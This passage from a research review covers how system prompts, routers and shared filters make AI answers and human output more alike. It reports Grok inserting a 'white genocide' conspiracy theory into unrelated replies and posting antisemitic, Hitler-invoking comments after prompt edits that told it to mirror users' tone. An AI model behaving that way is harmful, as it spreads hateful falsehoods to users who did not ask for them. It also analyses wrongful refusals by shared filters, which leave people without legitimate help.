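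The next incident affected answers on every subject. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt for the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) describes one such reply, to a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics.

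xAI stated that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It called the edit unauthorized and said that whoever made it had got around the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company reversed the edit and began publishing Grok's prompts, as IT-Online reports.

This is the clearest case of homogenization among the Grok incidents. People who asked about different things received the same unrequested content in their answers. The size of the effect is unclear because xAI did not say in its statement how many replies were affected.

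In early July, xAI told Grok to assume the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Users soon noticed a shift to the right. In one reply, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank (Fortune, 2025). Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*).

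xAI gave a somewhat different explanation for the antisemitic posts. It said that an update had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company ran experiments to find which lines were responsible and named three, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

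The line about tone should make Grok's replies vary more between users. It should lead Grok to answer a polite post politely, but it may also lead Grok to answer an extremist post with extremism. If xAI's account is right, part of the problem was that Grok followed its users too closely. Outside researchers can't fully check this account, but xAI did test the lines.

### Did the edits move answers or make them more alike?

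To measure the political effect of these edits, the New York Times put 41 questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on the government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

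A business version of Grok without xAI's editorial instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. This is better evidence about real system prompts than any of the format experiments, because the reporters used the actual prompt text. It also suggests that the prompt made Grok less like its competitors. The range of political answers across all chatbot users may have grown as a result, even though Grok's users hadn't chosen the change.

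*Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to audit models for ideological bias, made a similar comparison under more controlled conditions. It added a conservative Christian slant to Grok 4's published system prompt while keeping the prompt's structure and tone. The auditing method, which needs only the model's outputs, appeared to work on both this long prompt and short artificial ones. Both tests can detect a change in a model's answers, but neither measures whether people with different views receive more similar answers than before.

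How much a shared system prompt narrows answers depends partly on how much they would differ between users without it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) gave several assistants a user's position on abortion and later asked about guns. Only Grok's answers about guns followed the user's position on abortion. Similarly, Claude's advice in Pourdavood's experiment hardly changed with the user's country. If most assistants already give nearly everyone the same political answer, a system prompt has little variation between users to remove, and it mainly determines which answer everyone gets. But users who state their views on the topic itself may get more tailored answers, and a system prompt could remove that tailoring.

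A system prompt that pushes answers in one direction can also make them more alike if the push is strong enough. Suppose three users would get answers at 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and a new prompt moves every answer one point to the right. The answer at 5 can't move any further, so the users get 4, 5 and 5. The variance falls from 0.67 to 0.22, even though the prompt's author only wanted to change the average.

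When a company tells its model to be neutral, the answers users receive can become more alike even if their average doesn't change. For example, two users who would have received answers at 2 and 4 on a left-right scale might both receive a 3. Some users may prefer this, particularly if the earlier answers merely flattered their opinions. An audit that checks only for a left or right slant would miss the lost variety. To detect it, the auditor would have to ask each question as users with different stated views, both with and without the prompt.

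## Do routers narrow or widen the range of answers?

A router can narrow or widen the range of answers, depending on how it spreads requests across models and how differently those models answer. Many routers end up sending nearly every request to one model, which removes most of the variety the others would have added. One research team has trained a router to widen the range, with modest success. None of this work has measured whether people who want different things receive different answers.

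### How a router chooses

Most routers predict how well each available model would answer a request, subtract a penalty for cost, and pick the model with the highest score. The router that Agrawal and Gupta (2025), in *LLMRank*, describe is a typical example. It first extracts features from the request, such as the type of task, the difficulty, the knowledge required and the length. A small neural network then estimates a score for each model:

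score = quality − k × cost

The operator sets k, which determines how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per answer, a strong one costs 10, and k is 0.01. For a wedding toast, the router predicts a quality of 0.80 from the cheap model and 0.84 from the strong one. The scores are 0.79 and 0.74, so the cheap model writes the toast. For a difficult tax question, the predicted qualities are 0.40 and 0.80, the scores are 0.39 and 0.70, and the strong model answers. If k were zero, the strong model would get both requests.

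Agrawal and Gupta tested their router on RouterBench, a public collection of requests with answers from 11 models. With k at zero, the router averaged 0.843 for quality at about a third of GPT-4's cost, while GPT-4 alone averaged 0.812. With the heaviest penalty for cost, the router's average fell to 0.743.

The training data record how good each answer was, but not whether it suited the person who asked, so they don't teach the router that one user likes jokes and another likes psalms.

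### How a router collapses onto one model

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) trained three routers to choose among four Gemma 4 models of different sizes. An AI judge graded the models' answers, and the correct choice for each request was the smallest model that got full marks. The smallest of the four was the correct choice for 79.3% of the 12,000 training requests, so a router could reach that accuracy on them by always picking it.

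The trained routers almost always picked the same model and scored between 79.27% and 79.40% on new requests. Replacing the request features with random numbers gave a score of 79.30%, as did shuffling the correct choices.

A router trained for accuracy picks the model most likely to be the correct choice. The largest model was the correct choice for only 4.2% of requests, and the smallest was correct for about 19 times as many. The router should therefore prefer the largest model to the smallest only when a request contains a clue that is at least about 19 times as common in requests that need the largest model as in requests the smallest can handle. Few words or other features differ that much in frequency between the two groups.

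Garg and Sagtani also trained a router with extra weight on the rarer choices. It used all four models and correctly identified 55% of the requests that needed the largest one, but its overall accuracy fell to 41.6%. An operator who looked only at accuracy would keep the collapsed router, even though its choices can lead to bad answers. For a question about which supplement a breastfed newborn needs, the collapsed router chose the smallest model, which answered "Rickets", the disease the supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly.

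Routers can also collapse onto the most expensive model. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) steadily raised the budget per request on RouterBench, and several routers ended up sending nearly every request to GPT-4. A perfect router, which picks the cheapest of the models that do equally well, would send GPT-4 less than 20% of requests. The shares that Agrawal and Gupta give for perfect choice amount to an effective 6.3 of the 11 models by the entropy measure used earlier for answers, compared with one for a fully collapsed router.

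To find the cause, Lai and colleagues split the scores each router gave a model into the model's average score and a part that varied with the request. When an expensive model and a cheaper one would do equally well, one common type of router preferred the expensive one 97.6% of the time. This preference disappeared once they removed the average scores. The router had mostly learned which models are good overall, which is little help in deciding which model should answer a particular request.

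### Do better routers spread requests more widely?

More sophisticated routers seem to have the same problem. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than a perfect choice of model. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and one of them simply looks up similar past requests and checks which models handled them well.

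The routers that Lu and colleagues examined kept favouring the models that were strongest overall, even on questions that few models could answer, where correct answers were spread more evenly across models. Training the routers on 302,000 requests instead of about 23,000, with a larger, fine-tuned text encoder, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

But routers with similar accuracy can make different choices. On one benchmark, some pairs of leading routers picked different models for up to 70% of requests. Their accuracy was still nearly equal because the requests that only one router got right were split about evenly between the two. So if two products use different routers, their users may get answers from different models even when the products perform equally well.

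Commercial routers usually send questions to more than one model. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, a study from the company Fastino Labs, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six of these routers in 14 settings on 800 benchmark questions. Most sent nearly all questions from the same source to one model, however hard each question was. Two people who both ask such a router to write a toast would therefore probably get the same model, even if the router uses many models overall.

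The router Orca spread each kind of question over dozens of models. It was also the least accurate for its cost, scoring 10.5 points below a random mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 that cost the same. No other router beat the random mix either, though the smallest gap, one point, could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues found little evidence that models specialize. They could predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from the model's overall ability and the question's difficulty, nearly as well as with a more complex analysis that allowed for specialties. This suggests that a router loses little accuracy by ignoring specialties, but it doesn't show how much variety it loses in open-ended answers, since two equally able models may write very different toasts.

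### When collapse narrows answers

When a router collapses onto one model, users lose the differences between models but still get the variation among that model's own answers. The loss is small if the models already gave similar answers, as the similarity scores from *Artificial Hivemind* illustrate.

If users are split evenly between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two random users have an even chance of being on the same model. The similarity of answers was 0.88 within GPT-4o and 0.75 between the two models. If it is also 0.88 within Claude, the average similarity between two users' answers is about 0.815, and moving everyone to GPT-4o raises it to 0.88. If the split were instead between two versions of GPT-4o, with a similarity of 0.82 between them, the rise would be only from 0.85 to 0.88. Routing may therefore remove less variety when the choice is among one company's models than when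 it is among several companies' models.

The effect also depends on what the router replaces. Suppose half of users want a solemn toast, scored −1, and half want a funny one, scored +1. One model's toasts average −1 and another's average +1, with a variance of 0.2 for each model.

| Who gets which model | Total variance | Part that follows users' tastes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
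| Each user chooses the model that suits them | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Everyone gets the solemn model | 0.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| A router splits users evenly, regardless of taste | 1.2 | 0 | 2.2 |

The router in the last row produces as much variety as free choice, but users are no better off than if everyone got the solemn model. Real routers could do better or worse. If a router sends all toasts to the same model because they are easy, the result matches the second row. If users say what tone they want and the router uses that, the result could approach the first row. But the router can't respond to tastes that users never mention.

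The first row also overstates the benefit of free choice, because most people keep the default. If everyone starts with the solemn model and a tenth of those who would prefer the funny one switch, the average squared error falls only from 2.2 to 2.0. Replacing a menu of models with a router may therefore change most people's results little but make results much worse for the few who used the menu.

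### A router trained to widen the range

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a router to pick the model that would produce the best range of answers to each request. They used 18 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. They asked each model to list every answer it could, and repeated this until they had 50 answers per request. The main set was 1,000 requests from real chatbot users, including one for a simple way to remember the formula for tangent.

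They scored each set of answers with a measure called diversity coverage. One program removes answers that mean the same as an earlier answer, and another grades the rest from 1 to 10. The grades are then added up and divided by the highest possible total:

diversity coverage = (sum of the grades of the distinct answers) / (50 × 10)

Fifty copies of a perfect answer would score only 2%, while fifty different answers with a grade of 5 would score 50%.

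No model was best for every kind of request. On 70% of the requests, one model beat all the others by at least 5%, but the best model varied a lot. Liu and colleagues trained their router on most of the requests and tested it on 200 others.

| Choice of model | Diversity coverage | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model for each request | 18.1% | 27.8 | 3.7 |
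| Best single model | 23.8% | 42.6 | 3.0 |
| Trained router | 26.3% | 38.1 | 3.6 |
| Perfect choice for each request | 33.0% | 38.8 | 4.5 |

Choosing models at random did worse than using one good model throughout, because most of the models gave more repetitive answers than the best one. Taking half of the answers from each of the two best models was no better than using the best one alone. A system that uses many models can therefore offer a narrower range of answers than a system that uses one well-chosen model.

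The best single model was one of the smallest, a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which produced many distinct answers of rather low quality. The router scored higher because its answers were better, but it narrowed the range in the sense that it produced fewer distinct answers.

Liu and colleagues also tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models gave better answers than the small OLMo model, but only 24 to 28 out of 50 were distinct, and their diversity coverage was between 18.8% and 21.5%. None of the five was best for every request either.

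The router's advantage depends heavily on how the request is worded. Most people ask for one toast, not a list of as many as the model can produce. When Liu and colleagues asked for one answer at a time, the best single model scored 18.5%, a router trained on single answers scored 19.1%, and the router trained on lists scored only 14.8%. On a separate set of 92 requests, the main router's lead over the best single model was not statistically significant, but another version's lead was.

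The study measures the range of answers to one request, not differences between users. If a thousand people ask for a toast in the same words, this router sends them all to the same model. The toasts may be better as a set than before, but which one each person gets is still random unless the product lets users choose from several.

### What happened to ChatGPT's router

The router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in August 2025 chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. At the same time, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu, which set off the protest. The router probably explains much of that month's rise in free users' use of reasoning models, by introducing many of them to a kind of model they had never chosen themselves.

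The switching in sensitive conversations that Turley explained in September 2025 could make answers more alike if it moved conversations from different models to the same one after users mentioned a death in the family. It could also give those users better answers.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan than Plus, but kept it for others. In mid-2026, OpenAI let people with access to the full menu turn automatic switching on or off. It was on by default, according to TechRadar.

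By early December 2026, ChatGPT relied much less on automatic routing, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Free users and Go subscribers get GPT-5.6 Luna as it rolls out, and their Think button for harder questions uses the same model. Users on higher plans choose a model and how long it should think. ChatGPT Business still has a setting for automatic extra thinking, and ChatGPT may switch models when a user reaches a usage limit.

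In October, OpenAI said that the Instant setting on Plus and Pro would not switch to a higher thinking level even if the user asked it to "think harder". ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety.

In August 2026 OpenAI also brought ChatGPT's Instant and Thinking settings closer together in tone, so that moving up to Thinking would not feel like "switching to a different model with its own tone or style". This makes ChatGPT more predictable for each user but reduces the variety that choosing between the two settings can provide.

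The protest over GPT-4o shows that some users were strongly attached to the model and to being able to choose it. Neither the complaints nor the usage figures measured how much answers differed, so they don't show that the router made answers less varied. When OpenAI withdrew the router from free users in December 2025, it could have tested this by comparing the answers they got to similar questions just before and just after the change, with users on plans that kept the router as a control group.

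## Do shared layers make the same people suffer the same errors?

If several products share a faulty layer, it will probably fail the same people in all of them. Nobody seems to have measured this for rewriters, routers or system prompts. Most of the evidence comes from hiring, where many employers buy their screening software from the same few companies.

### How two firms can lose by sharing an algorithm

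Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region that grows only one crop. Similarly, a fault in a shared algorithm can affect everyone who relies on it. Kleinberg and Raghavan show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such a fault.

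In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms pick in random order, and each hires the highest remaining candidate in its ranking. A firm can rank the candidates itself, with errors unrelated to the other firm's, or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms.

Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In a firm's own ranking, each pair of candidates in the wrong order halves that ranking's probability, so the best candidate comes first 57% of the time. In the vendor's ranking, each wrong pair multiplies the probability by 0.46, so the best candidate comes first 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

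| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the vendor's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the vendor's ranking | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm does better with the vendor's ranking whatever its rival does, so both firms use it. They average 1.236, but would have averaged 1.241 if both had used their own rankings.

The firm that picks second bears the loss. If both firms use the vendor's list, the second firm gets that list's second choice, worth 1.00 on average. If both use their own lists, the second firm averages 1.05, because it may spot a good candidate whom the first firm overlooked. Each firm still benefits on balance from using the vendor's list. When the rival already uses it, a firm that switches to it gains 0.043 if it picks first and loses 0.029 if it picks second. But a firm that picks first with a better list takes the best candidate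 more often, leaving its rival a worse choice, and neither firm takes that into account.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a loss is possible under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that picks second must do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. The type of ranking error in the example always meets both conditions. Under Plackett-Luce, another standard model of ranking, sharing a ranking has the same effect as using independent, equally accurate ones.

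The losses are also small. They are about 0.5% in the example, and they disappear if the vendor's list ranks the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. One of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples has a loss of about 4%.

The result depends on firms competing for something only one of them can have. Two chatbots can give the same good answer to different people, so companies that adopt the same rewriter would not usually lose in this way. The harm to users the rewriter fails is a more serious concern.

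### Failing everywhere

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced a measure of how often the same people fail everywhere, which they call outcome homogenization:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

The denominator is the share of people whom every system would fail if errors were independent. If H is 1, the share whom every system actually fails is no larger than chance would produce.

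Suppose three AI services each wrongly refuse to help 10% of people. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of people (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get no help from any of them. If one shared filter causes all the refusals, the services refuse the same 10%, and H is 100. Even if the filter causes about half of each service's refusals and the rest are independent, about 5% of people get no help from any service, and H is about 50.

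Each company would see a refusal rate of 10% in all these cases. But among a million people who try all three services, independent errors leave 1,000 with no help, while the shared filter leaves 100,000. An advantage of the shared filter is that 900,000 people never get a refusal, compared with 729,000 when errors are independent. Whether that makes up for the exclusions depends on what people are asking for. Bommasani and colleagues argue that losing one opportunity, such as a job or a loan, need not be a harm, but losing all of them is. Few people would suffer much without help on a wedding toast, but going without an explanation of a court summons could be serious.

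A high H doesn't prove that a shared component caused the refusals. Suppose a fifth of people ask about subjects that sound dangerous, and each service independently refuses half of them and nobody else. Each service's refusal rate is still 10%, but 2.5% of people get no help from any of the three, so H is 25 even though the services share no components.

### Sharing data and sharing models

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components raise H, counting a wrong prediction as a failure. In one group of experiments, they trained models on records from German loans and a US census survey. The models predicted different things about each person, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In some sets of models, every model learned from the same people's records, while in others each model learned from separate records drawn from the same source.

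Sharing records generally raised H, though not in every run. Error rates were almost identical either way, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference. H was also higher when measured for individuals than for racial groups. An audit that only compares groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

In the experiments on shared models, the researchers trained pairs of models to detect earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities. The models trained from scratch had the highest H, although the researchers had expected pairs built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to fail on the same photos more often. They suspect that the models trained from scratch learned quirks of the celebrity photos, and that CLIP's much broader training kept the others from doing so.

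Among the models built on CLIP, H was higher when the researchers left CLIP unchanged and added a simple classifier than when they retrained it. They found the same with RoBERTa, a language model, though retraining under 0.1% of its parameters lowered H about as much as retraining them all. How much two systems share is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail the same people. If this holds for chatbots, two products built on the same model could still fail different users.

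### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence from real use is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. The company trained models for its clients on their current employees' game results. Applicants' results carried over to any other pymetrics application they made in the next 330 days.

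The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received a negative recommendation for all four. Of those who applied to ten, 4% received one for all ten. If each decision were independent and had the average rejection rate, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. This estimate is rough because rejection rates differ between positions. The study's own baseline accounts for those differences, and rejection for every position was still significantly more common than expected by chance.

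The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and the least successful applicant passed 52. When the simulated applicants applied only to positions linked to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants there were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would be if each company decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may come from having one company assess everyone. However, the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Even recruiters deciding independently would repeatedly reject some real applicants, so the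 excess probably overstates pymetrics' effect.

The study also shows how averages can hide harm to a group. Across all positions, Black applicants' success rate was within the range that US guidelines normally accept. But the rate was outside that range for 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The overall error rate of a widely used rewriter could hide a similar problem.

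### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Switching to a product with a different model helps less if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

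Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real résumés, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. Using a variety of language models reduced this to around 20%, and some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

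*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges the multiple-choice result. Some questions are hard for every model, and some wrong answers are especially tempting, so models can make the same mistakes without having anything in common. The example where H was 25 has the same problem. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty, the correlations in the same data shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative.

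But Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share makes a question look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors seemed unrelated. When they added other companies' models, the OpenAI models' errors looked correlated again. In the larger set, which consists mostly of open models, some of the similarity depended on who developed the models and which family they belonged to, rather than on which subjects they were good at. They conclude that this part is real monoculture, but leave the question open for the smaller set.

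When every model gets a question wrong, a user can't get a right answer by switching models, whether the cause is a shared component or the difficulty of the question. The cause matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because replacing a shared component won't help if the question is just hard.

### Can retraining make errors independent?

Companies might try to avoid shared errors by each training their own filter on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when this works for models that make yes-or-no decisions. Whether it works depends on whether an error comes from the data or from random choices made during training.

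Every model trained on data that leave out a group of people may fail that group. Suppose one user in a thousand writes in a particular dialect. A random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 37% chance of containing none from these users, and it takes about 4,600 messages to reduce that chance to 1%. If the original 1,000 messages include none, training more models on them can't make up for the missing information.

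Errors due to random choices in training are easier to deal with. Cohen and colleagues consider training methods whose prediction for a person rarely changes with the data sample if the random choices stay the same. Suppose such a method gets a person's case wrong 10% of the time, and changing only the sample changes its prediction 1% of the time. Then for at least 90% of samples, three models trained separately on the same sample have at most a 2.7% chance of all failing that person. The chance would be 10% with three copies of one model and 0.1% with three models trained on independent data.

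These methods need a lot of data, so it is usually more efficient to divide the data and train each model on a separate part. The proofs don't cover models that write text, but the distinction probably applies to rewriters too. If a rewriter has never seen a dialect, training it again on the same data is unlikely to help.

### When a shared algorithm helps applicants

When the number of jobs is fixed, however, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) compares a market where all firms use the same noisy score for each applicant with one where each firm makes its own assessment. If there are 1,000 applicants and 500 jobs, 500 people go without a job in either market.

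When firms share a score, anyone who scores high enough gets an offer from every firm and takes the one they like best. Separate assessments scatter the offers more, so more people end up at firms they like less. Applicants therefore do better on average with the shared score. Firms do worse, because one unlucky score can shut a strong applicant out of every job and let a weaker one in, while separate assessments give a strong applicant many chances.

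Sharing a language model also reduces the benefit of sending many applications. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same language model.

Peng and Garg say their results don't address biases that a shared algorithm might spread. The results also seem to offer little reassurance about chatbots, because answers aren't scarce the way jobs are. When a filter refuses one person, that doesn't free up an answer for someone else. In the refusal example, sharing the filter raises the number of people who get no help from 1,000 to 100,000.

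According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that excluded people could reasonably reject a monoculture if a feasible, low-cost alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to others. When the number of jobs is fixed, someone must always miss out, but separate filters for AI services could reduce total exclusion. Creel's argument therefore seems stronger for AI services, provided that separate filters are cheap enough and just as safe.

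### What this means for rewriters and filters

These studies examined classifiers, rankings and exam questions, so applying their findings to shared layers is an inference. But the mechanism is simple. In African American English, "she be working late" usually means that she often works late. If a rewriter changes this to "she is working late tonight" and passes on only the new version, even a capable main model will answer the wrong question. A user who switches to another product with the same rewriter will get the same error, and may conclude that AI in general doesn't understand her.

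A shared refusal filter could have a similar effect. If it treats every question about lethal doses as a threat, a nurse who needs to know what dose is dangerous will get a refusal from every product that uses it.

It is unclear how often competing products share such layers. Patsakis and colleagues found heavy copying between only a few pairs of system prompts, but products with different prompts can still use the same rewriter or filter. Even a layer in a single product can fail the same person repeatedly. If a service refuses 10% of requests at random, someone who tries three times has a one in a thousand chance of being refused every time. But if it refuses because of how the user writes, trying again in the same style won't help.

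A shared layer also makes errors easier to fix, since one correction reaches everyone who uses it. But the operator has to find the error first, which may be hard if it affects a small group and hardly changes the average.

### Should some decisions be random?

Leaving some decisions to chance is one way to stop the same people from losing everywhere. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose this for goods such as jobs and medical treatment. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argues that someone with a slightly weaker claim to a good should still have some chance of getting it. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has a 49% chance, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting the kidney. A weighted lottery would give both a chance, with better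 odds for the patient with the stronger claim.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a lottery would be very unfair if one claim were far stronger than the other. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving some places to the people with the strongest claims and allocating the remaining places by lottery among people near the cutoff. In one simulation, each decision-maker gave places to a quarter of people and allocated half of those places by lottery. The average benefit fell by about 2%, while the share of people who missed out everywhere fell by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers. With real data on unemployed people in Switzerland, a similar lottery made the allocation only 0.8% less effective at reaching those who would stay unemployed for at least a year.

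The same idea could reduce repeated refusals. Suppose the shared filter in the earlier example has uncertain risk scores for a fifth of people and refuses the half with the higher scores. If each service instead refused its own random half of that fifth, it would still refuse 10% of people, but the share refused by every service would fall from 10% to 2.5%.

However, chance would also help people with harmful requests. Someone who faces a 50% chance of refusal at each of three services has a seven in eight chance of getting an answer. Jain and colleagues limit their proposal to scarce goods and reject it for criminal trials, where the court must judge each defendant on the facts rather than against other defendants. A refusal filter is more like a trial, since it should judge whether a request is dangerous and has no fixed number of answers to give out.

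Consistency also helps users, who can learn a rule, plan around it and complain if it is wrong. They learn little from a random refusal about what to change. Randomness therefore seems unsuitable for most refusals, though it could be reasonable when an AI system helps allocate something scarce among people with nearly equal claims.

Having a person or a separately built filter review borderline refusals could help some of the people the first filter wrongly refuses, without leaving the outcome to chance. But a second filter trained on the same data may well misclassify the same dialect.

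## Does sameness in AI output carry over to what people write and believe?

On average, work that people create with AI help is slightly more alike than work that people create alone. A writing assistant that favours one side of an issue can also shift its users' opinions. Researchers know much less about whether either effect lasts, and few experiments separate the effect of everyone using the same AI from the effect of using AI at all.

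Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, warn that models may shape "not only how we write but how we think". To test that, researchers have to look at what people produce and believe, including after they stop using the AI.

### How much more alike people's work becomes

The broadest evidence is *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), which combines 61 results from 19 studies comparing people who used generative AI with people who worked without it. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a pooled effect of d = 0.334, meaning that similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random piece made with AI would have a higher similarity score than a random piece made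 without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. The analysis found no strong evidence that the effect differed between the other three kinds of task, which were writing, visual art and open-ended exercises like listing uses for a paperclip. The effect also appeared outside the laboratory, in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, but only a few studies made such comparisons.

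Other estimates are much larger. infoDOCKET's *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) summarizes an earlier meta-analysis of 28 studies, which found that working with AI made people's output more creative by 0.27 standard deviations but less diverse by 0.86. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas were more alike than people's in all five of its datasets, but the effect ranged from 0.380 to 5.538.

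Part of that range may come from how the statistic is calculated. It divides the gap between the groups by the spread of the scores, so a small gap can produce a very large effect if the scores hardly vary. An effect of 5 therefore doesn't mean that nearly all the variety has gone.

### Does the sameness come from the AI's text or from the people?

Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some writers get ideas for a short story from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative and better written than stories by people without AI, but the stories were also more like one another. The model supplied only ideas, so some of the similarity probably carried over into sentences the writers wrote themselves.

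In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) could trace the similarity more precisely because their software recorded every keystroke. They hired 38 freelance writers to write 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics, in random order: one alone, one with GPT-3 (a base model) and one with InstructGPT (a version with further training on human feedback).

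When a writer pressed the Tab key, the model offered five ways to continue the text. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They accepted about 70%, and each model contributed roughly a third of the characters.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between essays' main points (word overlap) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
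| Share of main points that were distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written with GPT-3 or without a model. Essays written with GPT-3 did not differ significantly in similarity from unaided ones. Writers used the two models about equally, so the amount of help can't explain the difference. But InstructGPT's five suggestions were more like one another, with an average word overlap of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3.

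The loss of variety came mainly from the text that InstructGPT inserted. The writers' own phrases were no more repetitive than when they wrote alone, and their own main points were about as varied with InstructGPT as with GPT-3. This suggests that people who reject a suggestion keep their own voice.

However, the experiment wasn't designed to detect lasting influence. The same people wrote in all three conditions, so if a session with InstructGPT had changed how someone wrote, the change could have carried over into their unaided essays, and the comparison could have missed it. Padmakumar and He also caution that repeated use might have different effects.

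### Does it matter that everyone uses the same source?

In Padmakumar and He's experiment, everyone who used GPT-3 shared a single model, but their essays did not become significantly more alike. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024) compared people who came up with ideas using ChatGPT with people who used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with short creative prompts. Each person's ideas were about as varied with either tool, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. The card users shared a source too, so sharing a source isn't enough to make people's ideas converge, and the source also has to give different people similar suggestions.

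*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest test so far of how a common source affects what people write. Participants wrote very short stories or proposed creative scientific hypotheses, for example about why the stars might be disappearing one by one. Some had help from a single model, Qwen3, and others from a mixture of five models from different developers, combined with a variety of personas. The researchers collected 50 pieces of work for each task with each kind of help.

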